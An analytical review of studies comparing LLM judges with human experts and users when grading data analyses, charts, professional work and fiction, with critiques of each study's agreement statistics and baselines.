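| News summaries (SummEval) | Experts | 0 of 6 | 0.48 |

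Models did best at identifying an opinion or a theme in a text. Every model failed on MT-Bench and SummEval, the two datasets closest to what LLM judges usually do, even with the more generous allowance for experts.

The two failures may have different causes. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's ρ_model was the same as on the emotional-support data, where it passed. But each MT-Bench annotator had rated only 82 items on average, compared with 640 for emotional support, so the small sample may partly explain the failure. On SummEval, GPT-4o matched or beat the left-out expert on fewer than half of the ratings, but adding four worked examples to the prompt often fixed this. In repeated samples of 100 ratings, the examples raised the average share of experts that GPT-4o-mini beat from 0 to 77%. Four examples probably wouldn't teach a model to tell good summaries from bad ones, so much of the failure may have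 come from using the rating scale differently from the experts. With the best prompting technique for each dataset, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets.

The newer *AltRA-Test* replaces one human annotation per item with the model's and checks whether agreement within the panel of annotators drops. By default, a model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the dataset. In many of the passing cases, the panel agreed more with the model's annotations included than with only human ones.

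### Differences between qualities of the same work

Comparing several qualities of the same work removes much of the confusion about what causes differences in agreement, because the items and usually the raters stay the same. Mukherjee and colleagues made such a comparison. Their judges came much closer to human agreement on verifiable requirements than on two criteria the study treats as subjective.

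In *JudgeProfile* (2026), people and LLM judges compared pairs of responses on specific attributes and also said which response they preferred overall. The majority of judges agreed with the majority of people on 54 of 55 attribute comparisons, but on only 13 of the 22 overall preferences for which there was a human majority. So the judges identified nearly the same features as people did but often preferred a different response.

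This overstates how often judges and people disagree in ordinary use, because the study classed most of the cases as contested. People also agreed less with one another on overall preference than on attributes. For a question about leftover bananas, their agreement was 1.00 on attributes and 0.40 on overall preference. Some of the drop therefore comes from disagreement among people.

In Judge-Bench, all the models' ratings of how engaging a reply was had low correlations with people's ratings. The best models varied by quality, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 ahead on whether a reply was plausible and whether a recipe was concise, and two Mixtral models ahead on coherence and factual consistency. Several of these qualities appear in only one or two datasets, so the low correlations for "engaging" could equally be due to the two sets of chats that people rated for it.

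Calderon and colleagues found that models did better on some judgements than others within the same dataset, and these differences don't match any simple division into objective and subjective. On skin lesions, every model passed on colour, such as whether there was a bluish glow, but models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On emotional support, every model passed on sensitivity, which sounds like the hardest quality to judge, but every model failed on four of the other nine qualities. According to the study, the difficult qualities often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context.

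On SummEval, most of the 2024 models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on factual consistency and fluency. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, gave high marks for consistency, as the experts did, but their alpha with the experts on fluency was negative. Grammar ought to be among the easier things to judge, so the explanation may again be how the judges used the scale. Both gave much lower fluency scores than the experts did, and alpha penalises differences in severity as well as in order.

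### Professional work

*GDPval*, which OpenAI published in September 2025, covers a wider range of work than any of these collections. Its full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, journalism and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared finished work without being told who or what had produced it. The comparisons took more than an hour on average.

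OpenAI built the automated grader on GPT-5. Its agreement with these experts is 65.7%, about five points below the experts' agreement with each other (70.8%). The measure gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner. A coin toss would score 50%, so the grader's score is about three quarters as far above chance as the experts' (15.7 points against 20.8). By that comparison the gap looks less trivial, though it is still small for work this complex.

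OpenAI found that the grader came closest to the human baseline on work by other developers' models and agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models. Its researchers link this to evidence that models tend to favour their own responses. Work by strong models is also harder to compare, and the experts agreed less about it. But the strongest model in the test was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, so that difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the result.

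There is no breakdown by occupation or type of task, which would be most useful here. An average gap of five points could come from no gap on spreadsheets and a large one on journalism, or the reverse. The public subset has only five tasks per occupation, so figures for single occupations would be very noisy anyway. The average also leaves out 12 tasks that the grader couldn't handle reliably, such as those needing the internet, a programming language other than Python, or the ability to hear sounds other than speech.

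*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* instead keeps the type of task the same and changes the field. Its AI systems synthesised sets of documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy, either in one step or through a series of prompts that told the model, for example, to question assumptions and look for what was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 favoured the structured version in all three fields, by 16–32%, and judges from two other developers also tended to favour it. The four human experts, who didn't know which version they were reading, were split. With so few experts across three fields, the study can't show whether they differed because of their fields or their personal tastes. Either way, the judges' consistency across fields is not evidence that experts in those fields would agree with them.

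### Do open-ended tasks always come last?

In *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked Claude Opus 4.7's grading against human annotators' on three kinds of open-ended task. Their benchmark tests whether models can switch between skills within a long task. Claude graded the steps that had no single right answer, and three annotators regraded 200 steps of each kind with the same rubrics.

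| Task | Pearson's r | Mean absolute error (0–1 scale) | Agreement on pass or fail | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 0.84 | 0.08 | 88.5% | 0.76 |
| Recalling and using context | 0.89 | 0.06 | 91.5% | 0.82 |
| Following instructions | 0.91 | 0.05 | 93.0% | 0.85 |

Creative writing comes last on every measure, but not by much. With 200 steps of each kind, the 4.5-point difference in pass-or-fail agreement could be due to chance, although the difference in correlation is harder to dismiss. He et al. don't describe the annotators as experts or report how well the annotators agreed with one another, so the size of the gap between LLM judges and human experts is unknown for all three kinds of task.

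The "creative writing" here is also fairly tame. One example is to write a narrative about an international crisis using data from earlier steps. A language model wrote the rubric, which gives 20 of 100 points for creativity and engagement and the rest for clarity, analysis, relevance and accuracy. We can't infer from good agreement on such a task whether the judge could recognise a good short story.

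The order can also change with the strength of the judge. Norman and colleagues ran the same 21 judges on MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences, and on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is correct. Four of the judges show the pattern.

| Judge | Released | Kappa on preferences | Kappa on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
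| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

Six of the 21 judges, most of them older or smaller models, did worse on correctness than on preferences. Checkable answers are easy to grade only for a judge that can check them, which would also explain GPT-4o's trouble with logic in Judge-Bench. The 2026 figure for GPT-5.4 may be too low, because Norman and colleagues switched off its reasoning.

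Kappa on preferences has hardly moved in two years, but on MT-Bench comparisons without ties, most of these judges already agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, so there is little room to improve.

Across these studies, strong LLM judges tend to agree with people more about specific, verifiable features than about overall appeal. The evidence for this is strongest where the same people rated the same work on both. Ranking types of task is much less reliable, because summaries, translations and reasoning can each come near the top or the bottom for agreement depending on the raters, the dataset and the age of the judge. None of the studies compares data analysis, fiction and scientific writing using expert raters and a human baseline for each, so any ranking of those three has to rest on separate studies with different judges and experts.

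## How far do judges differ from people on data analysis?

A data analysis can produce a single number, a chart, or a long report with code, figures and conclusions. LLM judges now grade all of these, usually when an AI agent (a language model that writes and runs its own code) has done the analysis. In the best available checks, judges agree with people on more than 90% of final answers but on only about 67% of comparisons between whole reports, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers measured the two figures in very different ways, so the gap between them isn't a direct measure of how much worse judges are at grading reports.

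### Final answers

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested in *LongDS-Bench* whether agents can keep track of a long analysis. They turned public notebooks from Kaggle, a site where people share datasets and analyses, into 68 tasks of about 33 questions each. Later questions build on earlier ones, so an agent might have to return to scores from twelve questions earlier and ignore every later change. Each question has a reference answer, often several numbers or a ranked list, and the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decides whether the agent's answer matches it.

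To check the judge, three annotators regraded 450 answers without seeing its verdicts. About half were answers that the judge had passed.

| | Annotator passed | Annotator failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 207 | 22 |
| Judge failed | 9 | 212 |

The judge and the annotators agreed on 93.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.86. The judge was slightly lenient, since annotators rejected 9.6% of the answers it had passed but accepted only 4.1% of those it had failed. If these rates hold for every agent, the judge adds about 2.6 points to the score of the best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro (48.5%), and 0.3 points to that of the worst, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (32.0%). Correcting for this leaves the agents in the same order but narrows the gap between first and last from 16.5 points to about 14. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also the judge, so it graded its own answers, but it came last, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

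Only one annotator regraded each answer, so we don't know how often two people would disagree. Xu and colleagues also don't describe the annotators as experts, and some of the 31 disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes. But people can be very consistent on narrow checks. In *MKA*, two human raters disagreed on only 0.2% of rubric criteria. If Xu and colleagues' annotators were nearly as reliable, the judge was wrong in most of the 31 disagreements.

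The same benchmark includes a harder grading task: identifying what went wrong in each failed answer. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sorted the failures into types, such as errors carried over from an earlier question. Annotators who labelled 200 failures without seeing Codex's labels chose the same type 81.5% of the time (kappa 0.75). For another 200, annotators saw Codex's label and evidence before saying whether they agreed. Agreement rose to 89.0% (kappa 0.87), even though Xu and colleagues had tried to include borderline cases in this set. Seeing the label probably biased the annotators towards it, which is a reason to distrust any check in which people see the judge's verdict before giving their own.

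### Short summaries

In *TimeSage-EV* (Yao, Kong and colleagues, 2026), agents analysed new releases of official statistics on subjects such as crop stocks and air travel. The agents answered set questions, which a program marked, and wrote a brief report, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged in three ways. For coverage, it checked whether the report contained each required fact. For faithfulness, it split the report into single claims and checked each against the evidence. For quality, it checked the report against a list of features that a good report should have or avoid. Human annotators then regraded 300 of GPT-5.4's outputs, with one annotator per output.

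| What the judge decided | Agreement with annotator | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of each claim | 98.4% | 0.92 |
| Coverage of each required fact | 94.5% | 0.88 |
| Quality, feature by feature | 76.0% | 0.67 |

Yao and colleagues suggest that agreement on quality is lower because quality is more subjective, but the listed features don't look very subjective. For a report on crop stocks, they include naming the month of the release and giving both the latest stock level and its change since the previous month. In one example, the judge gave only half credit for the stock figures, although the report contained both. A person could easily have given full credit. So some of the disagreement may be about when a feature counts as partly present, and clearer instructions could reduce it.

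The kappa for quality may also be too high. On the full benchmark, the judge gave GPT-5.4's reports an average of 91 out of 100 for quality, so it must have marked at least four-fifths of the required features as fully present. When labels are that uneven, 76% agreement can't produce a kappa above about 0.55. Yao and colleagues may have got a higher figure by also counting the absence of unwanted features, or by giving partial credit for near misses.

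The 94.5% coverage figure may include items that the judge didn't grade. In the easy and medium tasks, which make up two-thirds of the benchmark, a program marks many required facts as present by matching text. If the annotators regraded those items too, the figure partly measures how often the program agrees with people, and the judge's own agreement could be lower.

### Charts

Judges come close to experts on charts when they have a correct picture to compare with. *SciVisAgentBench* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to produce images of scientific data, such as fluid flows, molecules and biomedical scans. The judge saw the agent's image, a correct image and a rubric written by experts, and scored each criterion from 0 to 10. Twelve visualisation experts received the same materials and scored 65 criteria across 21 tasks.

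Ai and colleagues dropped two experts because they often differed from the rest, which raised agreement among the experts (alpha) from 0.67 to 0.72. They then compared three judges with the average of the remaining ten experts.

| Judge | Pearson's r with the experts' average | Mean absolute error (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.76 | 1.69 |

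All three correlations are higher than 0.72, but the fair baseline is one expert's correlation with the average of the other nine. If the typical correlation between two experts is also 0.72, the formula used earlier for the panel of managers gives:

0.72 × √9 / √(1 + 8 × 0.72) = 2.16 / 2.60 ≈ 0.83

The best judges are therefore about 0.02 behind a typical expert, and GPT-5.2 is about 0.07 behind. The true gaps are probably a little larger, because each expert scored the images once, while each judge's score is an average of five runs, which cancels some of its random error.

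Ai and colleagues also found that the judges agreed with one another (alpha of 0.82) more than the experts did. They counted five runs each of three models as 15 separate raters, so the alpha partly measures how consistent each model is across its own runs.

These tasks suit an LLM judge unusually well because Ai and colleagues included only tasks with one correct picture, and rewrote or dropped those that allowed several good solutions. Even so, they observed that judges and experts differed more on overall visual quality than on specific points, such as whether a structure had the right colour.

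Ordinary charts with no correct version to compare against are harder for LLMs to judge. *VISJUDGE-BENCH* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,090 charts and dashboards from the web. People scored each one from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including whether it distorts the data, how easy it is to read and whether its colours work together. GPT-5's overall scores had a correlation of only 0.43 with the human scores, compared with 0.48 for the older GPT-4o.

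Xie and colleagues describe the human scores as expert annotations, but the original ratings came from 603 crowdworkers, most of whom did not work in data analysis or visualisation. Three crowdworkers rated each chart, then three experts reviewed the ratings and could remove or adjust suspicious ones. The experts kept all the original ratings for nearly 73% of charts.

The study concludes that even the best general models fall well short of human experts, but its human baseline doesn't clearly support this. A crowdworker's ratings differed from the expert-reviewed scores by 0.55 to 0.59 points on average, depending on the type of chart, and GPT-5's differed by 0.55. The crowdworkers have an advantage in this comparison because their own ratings went into the final scores. But GPT-5's figure is for the overall score, and its average errors on single qualities were larger, from 0.65 to 0.86.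 If the crowdworkers' figure is an average over single qualities, GPT-5 is clearly behind them. The study gives no human baseline for correlation.

Averaged over the 12 general-purpose models, the correlation between the models' scores and people's was highest for readability and design style (both 0.41), lower for faithfulness to the data (0.30) and lowest for layout (0.18). The models were therefore not consistently closer to people on the more factual qualities. Neither the models nor the raters had the underlying data, so they could judge faithfulness only from visible signs, such as an axis that doesn't start at zero. Models often rated charts that had axes but no data as highly faithful.

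Training on human scores helped a lot. Xie and colleagues trained several small open models on 2,163 of the charts and tested them on 648 others. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best.

| Judge | Pearson's r with human scores | Mean absolute error (1–5 scale) | Average score given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 0.34 | 0.85 | 3.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training | 0.69 | 0.42 | 3.11 |
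| GPT-5 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 3.36 |

The human average was 3.13, so the trained model learned how strict the raters were. The higher correlation shows that it also learned which charts they preferred. When other models used the trained judge's feedback to revise their plots, their scores on a plotting benchmark rose by six points on average, while feedback from the untrained version lowered them by more than two.

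The overall correlation of 0.69 overstates how well the trained judge compares similar charts. People gave dashboards an average score of 3.56 and other charts about 2.91, so a judge gains some correlation just by scoring dashboards higher. Within each type, the correlation was 0.58 for single charts, 0.57 for groups of charts and 0.38 for dashboards.

The tests on scientific images and web charts differ in too many ways to compare directly. The judges of scientific images were newer models, and they were given a correct image and specific criteria. That help may explain much of their better agreement with people.

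Leaving less of the grading to the judge can also make chart grading more reliable. In *DV-World*, by Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), agents create, repair and adapt charts, many of them in real spreadsheets. For repairs, a program compares the result with the original, undamaged chart. For new spreadsheet charts, a program checks the numbers against a correct table, and Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the chart against a rubric that took experts about six hours to write, with the two scores counting equally. Meng and colleagues report that the evaluation system as a whole aligns closely with human judgement. Because programs do much of the scoring, this result doesn't measure how well the LLM judge grades a chart's appearance.

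### Whole reports

The most direct evidence on full reports comes from *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, November 2026), which describes a website where people submit their own data and questions. Two agents, using different models but the same software, analyse the data separately, and each produces a report along with its code and files. A typical report has 13 pages and takes 12 minutes. The user picks the better analysis before learning which models they were. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

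Three LLM judges then compared 500 of these pairs, also without knowing which models had written the reports. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with the user on 67.2% of pairs, MiMo V2.6 Pro on 66.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna on 66.2%. Ties weren't allowed and the order of the reports was random, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is about 0.33. Kappa was 0.86 in *LongDS-Bench*, where the judge had a reference answer.

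Sun and colleagues compared how often users and judges chose the analysis with more of a given feature. The judges' column is an average across the three judges.

| Analysis with | Users chose it | Judges chose it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% | +13.0 |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% | +11.3 |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% | +6.3 |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% | −6.8 |
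| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% | −7.3 |

Users and judges both leaned towards more figures, slower runs and more tool calls, which are single actions by the agent, such as running a script or opening a file. They differed in how strongly they leaned this way, but hardly differed on the number of words or tables. In their written explanations, the judges emphasised validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions.

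The users' preference for figures and pages is much weaker in the full set of votes. Across all 2,038 votes, the report with more figures won 57% of the time and the longer one won 50%, compared with about 70% and 69% in the 500 pairs. That gap is too big to be chance if the 500 were a random sample, and Sun and colleagues don't explain it. Users and judges did differ on the 500 pairs, which both groups compared. But users overall chose the report with more figures about as often as the judges did in the sample, so users and judges may differ much less on other pairs.

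A regression on all the votes gives firmer support for the effect of figures. It controls for which models were competing and for eight other features, including running time and number of tables. A one-standard-deviation increase in how many more figures a report had than its competitor was associated with 68% higher odds of winning. Extra pages had no clear effect once the regression included the other features.

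Always choosing the report with more figures would have predicted these users' votes about as well as the judges did. This rule would have matched the user on 69.7% of the pairs where the number of figures differed, while no judge matched the user on more than 67.2% of all 500 pairs. Agreement with users is therefore a questionable test of whether a judge can recognise a good analysis, since having more figures doesn't necessarily make an analysis better.

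The rankings differed too. Sun and colleagues ranked the models with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a rating R so that the chance of A beating B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

One ranking of 12 models was fitted to the users' votes on the 500 pairs, and a separate one to each judge's choices. The rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between the judge's ranking and the users' was 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-5.6 Luna was also one of the 12 models ranked.

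With only 12 models, a rho below about 0.59 is compatible with no relationship at all, so these figures are too imprecise to show which judge is best. Six of the 12 models also have ratings within 82 points of one another in the full leaderboard, so the best of the six would beat the worst only about 62% of the time. With 500 user votes, the order of those six is partly luck. A second set of 500 votes would produce a somewhat different ranking, and without knowing how different, we can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from the judges.

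### Are the judges wrong, or the voters?

Only one user voted on each pair, so *DSArena* has no human baseline. In the earlier example, graders who were each right 80% of the time agreed on 68% of items, so the judges' 67% could mean there is no gap. If *DSArena* users agree with one another as often as the experts in *GDPval* did (71%), the judges are only four or five points behind.

The study also doesn't measure how far judges differ from experts, because Sun and colleagues didn't screen the voters for knowledge of statistics. The voters did have an advantage over both the judges and any outside expert, because they had asked the question and knew what they wanted from the answer. A user who needs a clear chart for a meeting can reasonably choose the report that has one, but may be unable to tell whether the analysis behind the chart is sound.

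We can't tell from the users' stated reasons whether they noticed errors. Users gave reasons for 1,751 of the votes and could choose more than one. They chose "more complete" for 61% of those votes, "more accurate" for 49% and "better charts" for 32%. So users often thought the report they preferred was more accurate, but nobody checked whether it was.

Sun and colleagues found 37 pairs of reports in which the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. GPT-5.6 Luna and MiMo V2.6 Pro each chose the more correct report in 78% of these pairs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 68%, and users in 41%. The researchers take this as evidence that judges give more weight to statistical rigour and users give more to presentation.

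That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the judges themselves decided which report was more correct. A judge that prefers a report for any reason is likely to rate it more correct too. An independent statistician might have disagreed with the judges about some of the 37 pairs, and the users may have been right in those cases.

The users' 41% is also only 15 of 37 pairs. Coin tosses would land at least that far from half about a third of the time, so these cases don't show that users prefer good charts to correct analysis. Users may just as well not have noticed the difference in correctness. Even if a judge disagreed with users on all 37 pairs, those pairs would make up less than a quarter of its disagreements with them.

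One example does favour the judges. In an analysis of survival times, the user preferred the report by Claude Opus 4.6, which had stronger charts, while all three judges chose the one by GPT-5.6 Terra. Two of the judges said Terra's report allowed for censoring, which happens when a study ends before everyone's outcome is known. They also said it didn't treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. Both are standard requirements in statistics, so if the judges described the reports correctly, most statisticians would probably agree with them.

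Judges can also be swayed by signs of rigour that don't guarantee it. An agent may make many tool calls because it is checking its work carefully, or because its code keeps failing. A judge may also credit a reported validation check without confirming that the agent ran it properly. Sun and colleagues warn that automated grading that heavily rewards stated limitations and caveats can undervalue exploration and clear charts. *DSArena* can't show whether judges reward different qualities from those that experts value, because no experts took part.

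A better test would separate mistakes from differences in taste. Several statisticians could rerun the analyses for the disputed pairs and decide which report was correct before seeing any votes. Researchers could also plant an error in one of two identical reports, then count how often users, experts and judges chose the correct one.

Until someone runs such a test, how serious the disagreement is depends on what the judge is for. If a company wants to know which agent its customers will like, the votes are the right target, and the judges predict them poorly. If the aim is to train agents to do sound analysis, the votes may not be the right target. Sun and colleagues suggest using them to train reward models, alone or with automated checks of rigour. Without those checks, a reward model could learn to reward added figures whether or not the analysis is correct.

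## How far do judges differ from expert readers on fiction, poetry and other creative writing?

Experts can rarely check whether a judgment of a story or poem is right, as a statistician often can with a data analysis, so an LLM judge's measured performance depends even more on whose opinions serve as the reference. Researchers have compared judges with literary agents, graduate students, trained annotators, advertising professionals, Reddit voters and crowdworkers. Agreement ranges from none to 73% of pairwise comparisons. Experts and ordinary readers tend to prefer different stories, so a judge can't agree closely with both.

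Only one of the main studies, from 2023, compares judges with professional writers and also measures how well the professionals agree with each other.

### The 2023 test with professional writers

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, asked eight writers and writing teachers how they would assess the creativity of a short story, and reduced their 126 suggestions to 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels earned and whether the story avoids clichés. They took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story of similar length from a one-sentence summary of every plot.

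Ten other experts applied the tests, with three experts per story. They included professors of creative writing, literary agents and writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual US graduate degree for writers. They didn't know who wrote each story. The *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the tests, Claude's passed 30%, GPT-4's passed 28% and GPT-3.5's passed 9%.

The same three models then judged in the experts' place. The table compares the experts' agreement with one another to the highest agreement any of the three models reached with the experts' majority verdict.

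| Test | *New Yorker* stories passed | AI stories passed | Experts' kappa | Best judge's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than one level of meaning | 89% | 6% | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Original theme | 75% | 10% | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Earned ending | 92% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| No clichés | 92% | 22% | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Coherence | 92% | 37% | 0.27 | −0.01 |

Across all 14 tests, the experts' kappa averaged 0.41, and no judge's averaged above 0.04. The true gap is probably larger, because only the judges were scored against a majority verdict.

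Based on the pass rates, a grader that passed every *New Yorker* story on every test and failed every AI story would have a kappa of about 0.53 with a single expert, far higher than the judges had. So the judges missed the difference between published fiction and GPT-3.5's, as well as finer points of craft.

Disagreement among experts doesn't explain this. The judges did no better on the two tests where the experts agreed most, and they were at chance on one of them, subtext. But with only 48 stories, the kappa for any one test is imprecise.

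Judges can get a kappa near zero by going wrong in different ways. One way is to say "yes" to nearly everything, which the prompts may have encouraged. For example, the prompt about whether the fictional world was believable to the senses first told the model to list the details that appeal to each sense, which almost any story contains.

All three models are well out of date. A newer judge did much better in the study by He and colleagues, but that study used more conventional writing and did not clearly compare the judge with experts.

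### Pairs of texts with no obvious errors

A judge can often pick the better of two texts by spotting mistakes. To prevent this, Ying, Li and colleagues built WritingPreferenceBench (*Beyond Correctness*, 2026), a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in which both texts are meant to be competent. Twenty language models wrote responses to prompts in 51 categories of writing. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt.

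Annotators scored the remaining texts from 0 (off-topic or fundamentally flawed) to 3 (original and good enough to publish). A pair entered the dataset only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths weren't very different.

Fourteen models then picked the better text in each pair. Their average accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Doubao-1.5-Pro did best in English (68.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Chinese (62.7%). Models that reason at length before answering had no consistent advantage. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese.

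Many of the judges didn't score like guessers, although Ying and colleagues call the average indistinguishable from chance. If the pairs are independent, a guesser would usually score between 47% and 53% on the English pairs and between 46% and 54% on the Chinese ones. Nine judges scored above that range in English, and four scored below it in Chinese. In 58% of the Chinese pairs, o3 chose the text that the annotators had rejected. That is unlikely to happen by luck over 600 pairs, so o3 probably had a consistent preference that ran against the annotators'. The average is close to 50% partly because it combines judges that tend to agree with the annotators and judges that tend to disagree with them.

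The results also varied by genre. These are averages over the 14 judges.

| Type of writing | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 65% | 56% |
| Functional documents | 62% | 46% |
| Promotional writing | 60% | 38% |
| Non-fiction | 56% | 61% |
| Fiction | 53% | 66% |
| Role-playing | 50% | 47% |
| Humour | 49% | 45% |
| Scripts | 32% | 62% |

The order of the genres differs between the two languages. Scripts rank last in English but second in Chinese, and promotional writing ranks third in English but last in Chinese. The cause could be the languages or the annotators, since four people scored the English texts and seven others scored the Chinese ones. Either way, the table isn't good evidence that judges are good at poetry or bad at fiction.

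Some of the samples are also very small. The judges' scores for Chinese poetry and Chinese scripts are all multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests 11 pairs of each, although the study reports at least 20 per category in each language. According to the abstract, accuracy can range from 18.2% to 81.8% between genres. Both figures appear in the results for Chinese poetry, where they would mean 2 and 9 correct out of 11.

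The results for English scripts are harder to explain by chance. The scores are consistent with a total of 23 pairs, and three judges agreed with the annotators on only 4 of them. Random guessing would produce agreement that low well under 1% of the time. Few of the other judges did much better, so the models seem to share a preference in scripts that these annotators didn't have.

### How good is the evidence from WritingPreferenceBench?

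The 11 annotators the study calls experts came from a professional annotation service, passed a test in critiquing creative texts, and had eight hours of training. They have shown some skill, but they aren't comparable to the professors and literary agents in *Art or Artifice?*.

There is no human baseline either. The researchers chose only pairs on which at least two of the three annotators agreed, so an annotator's own preference matches the label somewhere between 67% and 100% of the time on average. The best judge in English, at 68.7%, is near the bottom of that range, and most of the others are below the range.

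In the English pairs, the preferred texts averaged 2.9 out of 3 and the rejected ones 1.6, so the annotators usually saw a clear difference. But the annotators had more guidance than the judges. Their rubric penalized rigid templates, such as a subheading at the start of every paragraph, and out-of-place technical words such as "quantum". The judges' instructions mentioned only creativity, style and emotional resonance. This difference may explain some of the disagreement, and giving the judges the full rubric would be an easy way to find out how much.

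The matching for length didn't fully work. Preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, although the medians (962 and 792) were closer. Ying and colleagues don't report how often the annotators preferred the longer text, so we can't tell whether always choosing the longer text would have beaten most of the judges.

The study also tested seven reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score outputs. Four of them give a score directly and averaged 52.7% accuracy. The other three write out their reasoning first and averaged about 65% over both languages. The abstract lists 81.8% for these three, but that is the accuracy of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs only. Another model of the same size and type scored 57% in English and 50% in Chinese.

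One of the lower figures is also doubtful. Two unrelated reward models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth, almost certainly because of a copying error. This matters because the study uses the Skywork model as evidence that larger reward models aren't better at judging writing.

If the 81.8% is correct, random error in the annotators' choices can't explain why the judges averaged only 55% in English, because another model predicted those choices much better. It is unclear whether that model did so by recognising good writing or by favouring longer texts.

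### Reddit votes

Judges look more capable when they are compared with popular votes. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,480 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as better.

Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs of stories to make the votes more meaningful. Every story had at least 10 votes, and the vote totals in each pair differed by at least 25%. The winning story had to be the later of the two, so it hadn't won by having more time to collect votes. The researchers also removed pairs until the longer story won about as often as the shorter one.

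Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the votes on 73% of pairs, GPT-4.1 on 70% and Llama 3.1 8B on 58%. The researchers also trained small reward models on about 44,000 older pairs from the same forum, and the best of these reached 78%. There is no human baseline, but this result shows that a judge can score at least five points higher than the best model without this training.

Predicting votes is a different task from recognising good writing. Winning stories often had a twist or a clever joke, which suits a forum that people browse for fun. Three of the prompts the researchers tried told the judge to predict which story would get more votes. The researchers kept the prompt that worked best for each family of models, so some judges may have been predicting what Reddit users like instead of judging quality.

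The two studies differ on whether reasoning helps. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model may need to reason before it scores creative work. In *LitBench*, training reward models to write out their reasoning first reduced their accuracy from 78% to 72%. Ying and colleagues base their conclusion largely on one reward model, and reasoning gave the ordinary judges in their study no clear advantage, so there isn't much evidence that reasoning helps.

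Fein and colleagues then tested new stories written by AI. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and one of the trained reward models picked the best and worst of each set. When 46 crowdworkers compared these, they chose the model's highest-ranked story 57% of the time and its lowest-ranked story 41% of the time. That preference is modest for stories ranked first and last out of 64. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge on the Reddit stories, predicted the crowdworkers' choices no better than chance. This result is weak evidence by itself, because with only about 40 pairs, a judge with a true accuracy of 60% could easily score close to 50%.

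It does fit a pattern, however. Judges did fairly well on LitBench, where people wrote the stories, and poorly on WritingPreferenceBench, where models wrote both texts. Judges may find it harder to tell good from bad in AI writing than in human writing, but the benchmarks also differ in many other ways, including their raters.

### Human stories against AI stories

Some studies mix human and AI stories and ask which kind each group of readers prefers. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) had 60 ordinary people and 60 language models write stories of about five sentences using three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Three groups then rated the stories for creativity on a five-point scale without being told who had written them.

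| Raters | Human stories | AI stories | Human minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | +1.25 |
| 96 non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | −1.20 |
| Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 (average) | 2.41 | 4.26 | −1.85 |

The LLM judges favored AI stories even more strongly than the non-experts did. They also agreed closely with one another, so a panel of all three would not have exposed the problem.

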